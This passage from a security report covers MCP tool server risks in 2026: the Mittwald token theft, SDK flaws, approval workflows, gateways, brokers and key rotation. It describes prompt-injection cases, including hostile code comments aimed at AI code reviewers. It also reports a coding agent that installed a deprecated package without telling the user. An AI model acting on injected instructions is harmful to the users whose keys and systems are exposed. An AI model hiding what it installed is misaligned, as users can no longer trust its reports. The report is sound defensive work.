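A waiting period, which npm, pnpm, yarn and uv now support, would have protected Corelight's workstation from most short-lived malware. But the server would still have run different code every few days as its dependencies changed.

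The two methods work well together. Suppose a company freezes its servers, updates the lock files every Monday and accepts only packages that are at least seven days old. An ordinary update then reaches its servers between 7 and 14 days after release. A nightly check can make an exception for fixes to known vulnerabilities and bring them in by the next morning. Since these fixes skip the seven-day wait, a person should look at what changed before installing them.

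Marketplaces that scan servers must also decide when to rescan them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* tested prioritizing the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking 5% of the registry this way caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next, and it could not catch new servers.

The study recommends rechecking an entry whenever its description's hash changes, which would mean about 39 checks a day across the registry. It also recommends checking every entry regularly, which would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly or 630 if done monthly. A scanner could easily handle that many, but it would be checking registry descriptions, which can stay the same while the tools change.

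The operator of a hosted server decides how long to wait before installing updates and how often to conduct reviews. A security fix or a malicious dependency reaches every user as soon as the operator installs it.

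## October and November 2026: session tokens stolen through a hosted server

On November 4, 2026, the German web host Mittwald discovered that an attacker had broken into its tool server eight days earlier. Many customers shared this server, and the attacker had read the session tokens of people who used it. The server was genuine and came from a company that already hosted its users' websites, so checking where the server came from or choosing its author carefully would not have protected them.

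Mittwald mainly serves web agencies, which build and run websites for their own clients. Customers manage their projects in a control panel called mStudio, and the tool server let AI assistants do this for them. Mittwald advertised a single network address for everything from databases and domain names to mail and backups. Mittwald's *Getting Connected* recommended OAuth. The customer logged in through a browser and approved a list of permissions, and the client software then received a token.

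### Five minutes after registering

David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, gives the sequence of events, based on a report by Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, and on the company's FAQ:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 21 | The attacker first tests a flaw in the tool server |
| From October 23 | He acts like an ordinary customer, registers test accounts and tries simple injection attacks, which slip commands into fields meant for data |
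| October 27 | He registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| November 4 | Mittwald notices unusual behavior, locks his first account and switches off the tool server |
| November 5 | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker, and shuts off mStudio logins, SSH access to projects and new sign-ups |
| November 6 | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans find no more |
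| November 7 | mStudio and SSH access return |

Meyer wrote that the attacker disguised his access attempts and created diversions. The first test also took place on an evening when administrators were busy with PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, which many websites use.

A service issues a session token after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every request. Anyone who copies the token can act as that user without a password or a second factor. Mittwald urged customers to turn on a second factor and began offering passkeys, but these protect only the login and would not have stopped someone who already held a valid token.

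Each token gave access to every project its user could reach. For an agency, that could include the websites of all its clients, who may never have heard of the tool server. Mittwald found compromises in 56 projects, but the stolen tokens may have given access to many more. Those 56 projects could also belong to just a few agencies, because Mittwald has published the number of projects but not the number of customers or tokens.

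*Mittwald gehackt* (2026), an article by the competing Swiss host Cyberdine Systems, reports traces of access to files, databases or mailboxes in some projects. Mittwald informed those customers individually. It found no sign that anyone had published customer data.

### Cleaning up after the tokens

Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It told everyone who had used the tool server after October 27 to assume that the attacker had compromised their account. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) lists what these customers had to do:

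- change their mStudio password and turn on a second factor
- look through the API keys, project tokens and SSH keys in every project and delete any they did not recognize
- replace the credentials stored in their projects, such as database passwords, mail logins and keys to outside services
- warn everyone else who used those projects

An intruder with a session token could have added an SSH user that would keep working after Mittwald revoked the token. Customers therefore had to look for new keys as well as replace old ones, and the order of these steps mattered.

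The cutoff date suggests most of the stolen tokens belonged to people who connected while the attacker had access. If so, Mittwald could have prevented much of the loss by detecting the attacker sooner.

The attackers returned overnight into November 12 through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and again shut off mStudio, its customer center and SSH access. It told the German news site heise that nobody had taken over or defaced the website, and that it had found no sign of access to internal systems. Customers' own websites and mailboxes kept running. mStudio and SSH returned around noon on November 13, but the tool server stayed off, and Mittwald pointed customers to its command-line program instead.

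### An unpublished cause and an unproven claim

Mittwald has not said what the flaw was. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it is unclear whether the mistake was in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. A flaw in a library could affect other operators too. Meyer promised a detailed account for the week of November 9, but KIberblick reported on November 13 that it was still outstanding.

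According to Mittwald's documentation of the live system as of February 2026, the server ran the company's command-line program for each request and passed it the user's access token as an argument. On a typical Linux machine, other programs can read such arguments. The tokens that Mittwald issued to AI clients also contained the user's Mittwald access token, and the server kept its sessions in a shared database. An attacker who could run code on the server could therefore have looked for credentials in several places. The design may have changed by October, and the documentation doesn't show which route the attacker took.

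Meyer believes that the attacker used AI tools, which is plausible, but Mittwald has not demonstrated it. His evidence is that some steps in the logs are only seconds apart, when a person would have needed much longer. Martin points out that ordinary scripts are also faster than people. He asked Mittwald how it could tell AI tools from scripts, and the company did not immediately respond. The five minutes between registration and break-in are also weak evidence, because the attacker had first tested the flaw six days earlier and could have prepared everything by then.

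### How one server can mix up its users

A hosted server may keep many users' requests, replies and tokens in the memory of a single process (one running copy of a program), so its code has to match each item to the right user every time. A programming mistake can expose one user's data to another, a risk that a local server normally avoids because it works for only one person. A developer who tests the hosted server alone may never see a mix-up, because some mistakes appear only when two people use it at once.

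On October 20, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript library. None of the flaws affected local servers. The most serious flaw, explained in KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), could send one user's reply to another. Suppose two companies use the same hosted copy of the email server:

1. When the server starts, the operator's code creates one object to handle messages and uses it for every client.
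2. Each company's client numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. Both clients send request number 2 at about the same time.
4. The library uses the number to decide where a reply belongs, so it can send the first company's emails to the second.

This can happen without an attacker. The faulty pattern was also in the sample code of the project's add-on packages for Express and other web server software. Developers who followed the samples probably copied the flaw, and pinning or attesting the library would not have helped them. The library's older 1.x line has not had this flaw since version 1.26.0, which suggests that the maintainers fixed it there and then reintroduced it in version 2.

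For three of the five flaws, operators had to change their own code or settings as well as install the update:

| Flaw | Severity | What the operator must do besides updating |
|---|---|---|
| Replies can go to the wrong client | High | Create a new server object for each request or session |
| The server accepts tokens issued for another service | Medium | Turn on a new check and supply the service each token is for |
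| One request can exhaust the server's memory | High | Set a limit on the number of items in a request |
| A client can send keys to another website after a redirect | Medium | Nothing |
| Experimental tasks have no link to the session that started them | High | Nothing |

The second flaw matters when one login system issues tokens for several services. Suppose employees use the same login for the email server and an app for booking meeting rooms. Someone who steals a token from the booking app could present it to the email server. The server would accept it because the token is valid and the library never checked which service it was for.

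The new check is off by default, so an operator who only installs the update stays vulnerable. A scanner that looks only at version numbers would still report the problem as fixed. The memory limit is also off by default, and without it, anyone who can reach a vulnerable server may be able to crash it for all its users with a single request that needs no login.

The maintainers handled the misdirected replies differently. Version 2.3.0 refuses to share the object between clients, so a badly written server stops working after the update until its operator repairs it. Operators can't overlook the failure, although some may put off the update to avoid it.

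The fourth flaw is in the client. If a server redirected a client to a different website, the library could send API keys and the session ID to that site. With some redirects it also sent the content of the request, which could include a refresh token. KIberblick advises anyone who can't rule out such a redirect to replace the keys.

No source connects these advisories to Mittwald, although the attacker first tested Mittwald's server the day after they appeared. The server ran on Node.js, which many servers written in TypeScript use, but Mittwald's documentation does not name an MCP library. The flaws also do not obviously explain the stolen tokens. Misdirected replies would normally expose the results of tool calls, not session tokens, and accepting a token from the wrong service would not by itself reveal other people's tokens.

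Other shared servers have had similar problems without any fault in the library. Until June 2026, the tool server of commercetools, which makes software for online shops, used its own stored token for any network request that arrived without one, so anyone who could reach such a server could act with the operator's rights. The new version rejects these requests, but commercetools (2026) warns that this breaks clients that relied on the old behavior.

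CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55608* describes a narrower leak in a server for the automation tool n8n. In the server's multi-customer mode, one customer could read or delete backups left over from when the server had only one customer. Asana's June 2025 bug could likewise show one customer's projects to another.

### Separating servers and separating users

In the Smithery flaw, one stolen token gave control of the hosting platform and access to the more than 3,000 servers running on it. At Mittwald, the attacker needed only one server because all the users shared it.

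| | Control of the platform (Smithery) | A flaw in one shared server (Mittwald) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers within reach | About 3,000, by many authors | One |
| Credentials within reach | Keys for hundreds of services | Tokens for one service, each opening all of a user's projects |
| Separation that would have limited the damage | A separate organization or narrow token for each server | A separate process and token store for each user |

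A hosting platform whose servers each have many users needs to separate the servers from each other and the users inside each server. Mittwald's customers all used the same server, so separating servers would not have protected them. Separating users inside each server would have given little protection at Smithery, because the researchers had full control of the machine and could have read the memory of every process on it.

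The TypeScript library now enforces the least strict form of separation inside a server, which is a separate object for each session or request. This prevents mix-ups between honest users, but the objects share one process, so an attacker who can run code in that process can read them all.

A stricter design gives each user a separate process that holds only that user's token. An attacker who registers an account and breaks into his own process finds only his own token. The design uses more memory, and it fails if all the processes can read the same token store. Some part of the system still has to log everyone in, and a flaw in that part would expose every user.

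Narrower tokens limit the damage even if the separation fails. KIberblick recommends checking whether a provider can restrict a token to certain projects or to read-only access. Mittwald's customers approved a list of permissions when they connected, yet a stolen token still gave access to every project the customer could reach. If an agency had been able to limit its assistant to one client's website, only that website would have been at risk.

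A rule that made mStudio accept these tokens only from the tool server's address could also have helped. The attacker would then have had to send requests through the tool server, if the flaw allowed that. A similar rule protected Okta in the Salesloft theft.

Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, disclosed a different kind of breach in the same month, and none of these measures would have helped it much. According to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026), a tool server in the company's test environment required no login and had administrator rights over a cluster of machines. The attacker later used stolen machine credentials to enter parts of the production systems and query a customer database. The problem was the tool server's own rights, so Chainstack needed to require a login, narrow those rights, and use test credentials that did not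 work in production.

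## Late 2026: how organisations approve, contain and withdraw tool servers

Every check described so far misses some attacks, so careful companies combine several in one workflow that covers a tool server from first request to removal. Errico and colleagues proposed parts of this workflow in November 2025, including private registries and gateways. By late 2026 some major AI clients could enforce a list of approved servers, and security agencies in several countries had published advice.

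### From inventory to withdrawal

The workflow below combines Microsoft's description of its internal process with government guidance, and assigns each step to a typical role. No agency prescribes a complete workflow.

| Step | Person responsible | Record kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Security team | Every server, with its owner, version, host and keys |
| 2. Request | The employee who wants the server | What the server does and which data it needs |
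| 3. Review of publisher and code | Security reviewer | Findings, source commit, list of dependencies |
| 4. Approval of one exact version | Manager of the system the server will open | Decision, version, hashes, expiry date |
| 5. Listing in a private registry | Platform administrator | The approved entry and its owner |
| 6. Restricted running | IT operations | Permissions, allowed addresses, logs of tool calls |
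| 7. Re-review on change | Security reviewer and server owner | Differences between the old and new versions |
| 8. Withdrawal | Server owner, or the security team in an emergency | Date, machines cleaned, keys revoked |

The inventory comes first because a company can't review or withdraw a server it doesn't know about. AI coding agents make the inventory harder to keep by choosing servers themselves. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research by Glow Labs, part of a security company. The researchers read transcripts of sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated tool server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. The study included only sessions with a deprecated server, so it doesn't show how often agents install or suggest one.

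In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub server and the agent chose an old one from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own. The maintainers archived Anthropic's version in May 2025 and no longer fix it. The researchers found four serious flaws in the archived servers, including one that lets a hidden instruction on a web page run any command on the developer's machine. The deprecated packages they counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

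Ordinary inventory tools miss these servers. A server started with `npx` does not appear in a project's list of dependencies or among the laptop's installed applications, so the company has to search the laptop itself. Telling the agent to check a package before installing it may not help. One agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

Microsoft wants to combine data from laptops, code repositories, code editors and its gateway in one list, but describes much of this as a goal. In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends scanning a company's network for unauthorized servers and recording each server's version and patch history.

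The request should be specific enough to test. At Microsoft, a server's owner declares its tools, the data it touches, how callers log in, where it runs and who responds to problems. The owner of the email server from the first section might state that it searches one support mailbox and never sends mail. If the reviewer then finds a tool for sending mail, the server doesn't match the request.

The reviewer first checks who published the server. Asking Postmark whether it had released `postmark-mcp` would have shown whether the package was genuine, without anyone reading the code. Microsoft then checks that the server has a full list of components and no credentials in its code. Its testers connect as a client would, save the tool descriptions, try prompt injection, and confirm that the server can reach only approved hosts. The NSA advises companies to choose maintained projects and to apply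 their strictest code review to tool servers.

The person who approves the server should be responsible for the mailbox, since they know best how much harm a leak would do, and should not be the person who requested the server. The approval covers one exact version, its dependencies and its tool descriptions, because the dependencies and descriptions can still change if only the server's release is pinned. The approval has an expiry date so that somebody reviews the server again even if nobody reports a problem.

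A private registry then lists the approved version for employees. The NSA suggests using MCP's own registry service for this. A commercial product described in JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* also generates the settings that restrict a client to the list. This avoids the common problem of the list people read slowly diverging from the list the software enforces.

A re-review can happen only if somebody notices the change. Microsoft compares each tool's description with the approved one when a client connects, and blocks calls if the two differ.

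People tend to forget to withdraw tool servers because nobody asks them to. A server needs withdrawing when its author abandons it, its owner leaves the company, or nobody uses it any more. The administrator has to remove it from the registry and from users' machines, and the owner has to revoke its keys, which otherwise keep working after the server is gone.

### How clients enforce the list

By default, anyone using Claude Code can connect any tool server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes several ways administrators can restrict this. The strictest is a file containing a fixed set of servers that users can't add to. With an allowlist, users choose their own servers, but Claude Code loads only those that match an entry. A denylist blocks known bad servers and allows everything else.

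Claude Code checks the denylist first, and no other setting can override a match. It then checks the allowlist, which is binding only if the administrator also turns on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Without that setting, users can add allowlist entries in their own settings file.

Each entry identifies a server in one of three ways:

| Entry | What it matches | How a different server could still get through |
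|---|---|---|
| Name | The label the user gave the server | The user can label any server `github` |
| Command | The exact command and all its arguments | A command without a version number runs whatever release is newest |
| Network address | An address, possibly with wildcards | The operator can replace the code behind the address |

Anthropic warns that a name is not a security control, but the second row of its sample allowlist relies on one. That entry approves the command `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem .`, which must match exactly but doesn't specify a version. Another entry is safer because it specifies a program already installed in a fixed place on the machine.

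Since August 2026, GitHub Copilot has offered allowlists and denylists with the same three kinds of entry. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), Copilot blocks servers when it can't read or verify the policy, so a typo in the policy doesn't silently remove the protection. Three clients enforce these lists: the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line program and VS Code.

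These policies work only in the clients that read them. A company whose developers use Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor has to maintain the list for each one. Even within Anthropic's products, a separate set of controls covers connectors that the desktop app supplies to Claude Code. A developer can also start a server from an ordinary terminal, where no client checks it.

When a new policy blocks a server that employees have already set up, the server disappears from Claude Code's list without a warning, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell people beforehand. An employee who doesn't know about the policy may think the client is broken and install the server somewhere else.

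Only an organization's Owners can change Claude Code's server-managed settings, and a change applies to everyone because Anthropic does not yet support separate settings for groups. An attacker who took over an Owner's account could therefore use this central policy to connect every employee to a hostile server. Claude Code limits this risk somewhat by accepting only network addresses for servers provided through these settings. It will not load an entry that contains a command to run on the user's machine.

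### Docker's catalogue

Docker builds and distributes tool servers as container images, and has published an unusually detailed account of how it reviews changes. Docker (2025) describes the process for local servers:

1. Each catalogue entry names one commit of the server's source code. Docker's build system rejects an entry that has no commit.
2. Every night, a program looks for newer commits. If it finds one, it opens a proposal to update that server.
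3. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read the proposed changes. They write a report and label the risk.
4. A critical finding blocks the update. High and medium findings produce warnings, and low ones pass.
5. A person reads the report and decides.

The proposal gives the reviewer a defined set of changes to read. In Docker's sample report, the AI reviewer rated a 23-commit update to a Stripe server a medium risk. Docker cites `postmark-mcp` as a reason to examine behavior as well as known flaws.

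Code submitted for AI review may contain a comment telling the reviewer to approve the update or reveal the company's keys. Docker therefore treats its AI reviewers as untrusted and runs them in a container with a read-only copy of the code and no direct internet access. A separate program keeps only their report and list of labels.

The reviewers still need an API key to reach their AI models. A proxy, a program that passes on network requests, holds the key outside the container and adds it to each outgoing request. A reviewer that followed instructions in a hostile comment would therefore have no key to reveal.

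This isolation protects the keys but can't guarantee an accurate report. A hostile comment could still lead the agent to call dangerous code harmless, and a busy person might accept that. In December 2025 Docker was reading the reports manually, but it planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the system. That would save a lot of work but remove the person who might notice a suspiciously clean report.

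By then, Docker had found several real flaws in other people's servers but nothing malicious. The process can therefore find mistakes, but whether it can catch a deliberate attack has not been tested in public. The commit requirement also applies only to local servers, not hosted ones.

A company that uses the catalogue still needs its own approval step. If its configuration requests the image labelled `latest`, the company receives each update as soon as Docker approves it. The company can instead request an image by its hash and change the hash after reviewing the new version.

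### Keeping keys away from the server

Even a well-reviewed server may be vulnerable, so the company should also limit what an intruder could take from it. The easiest way is to give the server fewer permissions. The email server only needs to read one support mailbox, so its key shouldn't allow access to the rest of the company's mail or allow sending.

The next step is to replace static keys with short-lived tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries co-wrote, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

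Something has to issue these tokens, and companies often use a broker, a separate service that holds the long-lived credential so that the tool servers don't have to. With a broker, a search of the support mailbox could work like this:

1. An employee asks the assistant about late deliveries, and the client calls the email server.
2. The email server identifies itself to the broker and names the employee.
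3. The broker checks that this server may read the support mailbox for this employee.
4. The broker obtains a token from the mail provider that can read only that mailbox and expires after 15 minutes. It records the request and gives the server the token.
5. The server searches the mailbox.

In a stricter design, the server never receives a token. It sends its request through the broker, which adds the credential before forwarding the request, as Docker's proxy does. An intruder in the server can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere, but can still send requests through the broker for as long as they have access to the server.

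A server should also not forward the token it received from the user to another service, a practice called token passthrough. The same token then works in several places, so a thief who steals it from one server can use it at the others. *Securing the Integration Protocol*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and a February 2026 guide summarized by Cyber Compliance Watch both advise against token passthrough.

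Limits on outgoing connections make it harder to send stolen data out. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that allows connections only to specific addresses and only for specific uses. If the email server could contact only the mail provider and the broker, malware like the code in LiteLLM couldn't send keys directly to an attacker's own address. The limit would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which sent its copies of emails through Postmark itself.

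None of these measures removes an attacker who still has access. The tool server needs new tokens to keep working, and the attacker can copy each one as it arrives. The attacker at Mittwald had about eight days. If tokens had lasted 15 minutes, he could have copied up to 768 from a server that ran the whole time (8 days × 24 hours × 4 tokens an hour). The short lifetime helps mainly after the company removes him, because any token he has copied stops working within 15 minutes.

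A broker can shorten the time an attacker has access if it issues tokens only when a user has made a request, and if someone investigates requests that arrive at odd hours. It can also cut off one server without disturbing the others. The tokens still need narrow permissions, because a single token that can read all the company's mail may be enough for an attacker.

### When a gateway holds all the keys

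Many companies also put a gateway between their clients and tool servers. Every call passes through it, so the company can check logins, limit requests and keep logs in one place. Microsoft recommends one for all its remote servers. Gateways often act as brokers too, which again puts everybody's credentials in one place, as Salesloft did with its customers' tokens.

The objection is correct about the worst case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent systems attract attackers because they gather sensitive data and keys. The attack on LiteLLM, itself a gateway, shows that a company needs to review its gateway as strictly as any tool server behind it.

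Moving keys to a gateway reduces the average loss only if the gateway is less likely to be broken into than each tool server. As a rough example, suppose a company has 40 tool servers with three keys each, and each server has a 2% chance of a break-in per year. Without a gateway, the company would lose an average of 2.4 keys a year (40 × 3 × 2%). If it moves all 120 keys to a gateway that also has a 2% chance of a break-in, the average stays the same, but a single break-in exposes all 120. If the gateway's chance is only 0.5%, the average falls to 0.6.

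So a gateway that stores keys reduces the expected loss only if it is harder to break into than a typical tool server. That is plausible, since a security team can maintain one program much more carefully than 40 programs by different authors. But attackers will try harder to break into the gateway, and the worst case is still worse than it would be without one. The figures are invented, and they assume the servers no longer hold any useful credentials.

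The company can limit the worst-case damage by not storing long-lived keys in the gateway. Where a service supports it, each employee logs in separately and the gateway holds only that employee's short-lived token. The company can also run separate brokers for separate departments, or keep the most powerful credentials out of the system.

Gateways are also fairly new, and the NSA describes MCP-aware proxies as limited and still maturing, and urges caution with sensitive data. When a gateway fails, it cuts off access to every server behind it, so employees will want a way around it. Each exception is another connection that the company can't see.

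### Which layers the defenses cover

The workflow relies on products that do different jobs, and buying several of them can still leave gaps. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assigned each of 49 attacks to the layer of an MCP deployment, out of six, that could stop it first. They then judged which attacks each of 13 existing defenses could detect, block or limit. The table gives the best result in each layer and the median across all 13.

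| Layer | Attacks | Best defense covers | Median defense covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 9 | 44% | 11% |
| AI application | 13 | 38% | 8% |
| Client library | 11 | 36% | 9% |
| Tool server | 6 | 50% | 33% |
| Network connection | 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% | 17% |

Only three of the 13 cover any attack on the network connection. Coverage is also limited in the AI application, the last place where a program can stop a tool call. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers put defenses where tools are easiest to inspect, which isn't always where defenses would be most effective.

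The 100% figure for the supply chain shouldn't be reassuring. It belongs to one product, Stacklok's ToolHive, yet ToolHive gets credit for none of the six individual attacks the paper lists. Those attacks mostly involve misleading names and descriptions. None involves a stolen publishing token, a poisoned build or a break-in at a hosting platform, which caused most of the damage in 2025 and 2026.

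The researchers judged what each defense is designed to do but did not test how well it works, so the percentages reflect only what the defenses are meant to do. A company can use the layers as a checklist, asking which of its products would stop an attack at each layer and who would notice if that product failed.

### Advice and binding rules

Most guidance on tool servers is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of outside components and a list of approved tools and versions. They also say that the people who design or operate the system, not the AI agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

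*A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, covers logins, sandboxes, finding servers safely and approval workflows. OWASP is a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises the guide in three principles: understand what a server is allowed to do, restrict and check its behaviour, and monitor it while it runs.

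CIS calls for company allowlists, signed software and provenance checks. Its guide creates no legal duty, although the guide's summary uses the word "requires". A customer could make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract.

The NSA prefers local servers for private data, to reduce leaks. This can conflict with what companies do after an attack. FutureSearch, for example, moved its server off its developers' laptops after the LiteLLM attack. A server on the company's own machines, isolated from employees' files, would largely address both concerns.

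In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that get out of control. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is law. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU have had to report certain security problems. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives these deadlines, the first two of which run from when the manufacturer learns of the problem:

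| Problem | Early warning | Full notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability that attackers are using | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| A severe security incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | Within a month |

Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). According to TechTarget, severe incidents include those that compromise sensitive data or put malicious code into a product. Ordinary bugs, and flaws that the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits them, do not count.

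The reporting duty covers products already on the market, while most of the law's other duties begin on December 11, 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The European Commission's July 2026 guidance is not binding, but regulators will probably follow it. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says manufacturers must report problems even in products they no longer support. They don't have to search their old products, but a customer's complaint can start the 24-hour reporting period.

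A company that sold a tool server in the EU and later stopped maintaining it would still have to report an attack it learned about, although it might not have to fix the flaw. The duty falls on the manufacturer, so a business that only uses the server does not have to report under this rule.

How the law treats a hosted service or a volunteer's free package is less clear. This may depend on whether the server is part of a larger product and whether its author earns money from it. The attack that put malicious code into MemTensor's packages came twelve days after the duty began and is the kind of event the law covers. Whether MemTensor had to report it depends on whether the law counts it as a manufacturer selling in the EU.

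None of these rules makes a company approve its tool servers, keep an inventory or use short-lived tokens.

### One compromised host and 36 keys

Suppose a company uses 40 tool servers, and a hosting platform that runs 12 of them reports a break-in. Each server has three static keys, so the attacker may have 36. Replacing a key takes one employee 30 minutes, including finding the right settings page and testing the server. Replacing all 36 takes 18 hours of work.

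The order of the work matters more than the total time it takes. An employee who replaces the keys one at a time leaves the last one working for almost 18 hours. If revoking a key takes five of the 30 minutes needed to replace it, the employee could revoke all 36 in the first three hours and spend the next 15 hours creating and testing new ones. The servers are out of service for longer, but the attacker loses access much sooner.

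A sensible order would be:

1. **Disconnect the 12 servers.** The administrator blocks their addresses in the gateway or client policy, so that employees don't send the attacker more keys. Someone also saves the existing logs before they expire.
2. **Revoke the old keys.** The employee starts with those that can create other keys, publish software or read the most sensitive data.
3. **Review the logs of every service that the keys opened.** The review starts from the earliest date on which the attacker could have had access, which may be long before the platform's announcement. Reviewers look for unusual exports, new accounts and new keys.
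4. **Remove what the attacker added.** The company also replaces any passwords or keys in the data that the attacker copied, as Cloudflare did after the Salesloft theft.
5. **Reconnect the servers on a clean host.** Each gets its approved version and new keys with narrower permissions. A new key on the old host could go straight to the attacker.
6. **Try the old keys.** Each one should fail. This test catches keys that the rotation missed, as happened at Aqua and Checkmarx.

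Several employees can share the work, with some starting the log review while others are still revoking keys. The company should practice beforehand. Microsoft rehearses with its emergency switches so that nobody uses one for the first time during a real attack.

An inventory saves time by showing which 12 servers were on the platform. Without one, the company might have to replace the keys of all 40 servers. A broker saves more time because it keeps most keys off the compromised host. The table assumes that every server has three keys. It also assumes that, with a broker, six keys on the 12 affected servers remain static because the services that issued them don't offer short-lived tokens.

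| Preparation | Keys to replace | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| No inventory | 120 | 60 |
| Inventory | 36 | 18 |
| Inventory and broker | 6 | 3 |

With a broker, the administrator blocks the 12 servers in one place, and the tokens they already hold expire within 15 minutes. This works only if the broker runs somewhere other than the compromised host. If the attacker also reached the broker, the company would have to replace every key it holds.

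The broker doesn't reduce how long the attacker has access before the breach is discovered, so the company still has to search for what the attacker read or changed. But the broker's log lists every token it issued to the 12 servers, so reviewers can start with the services those tokens gave access to.
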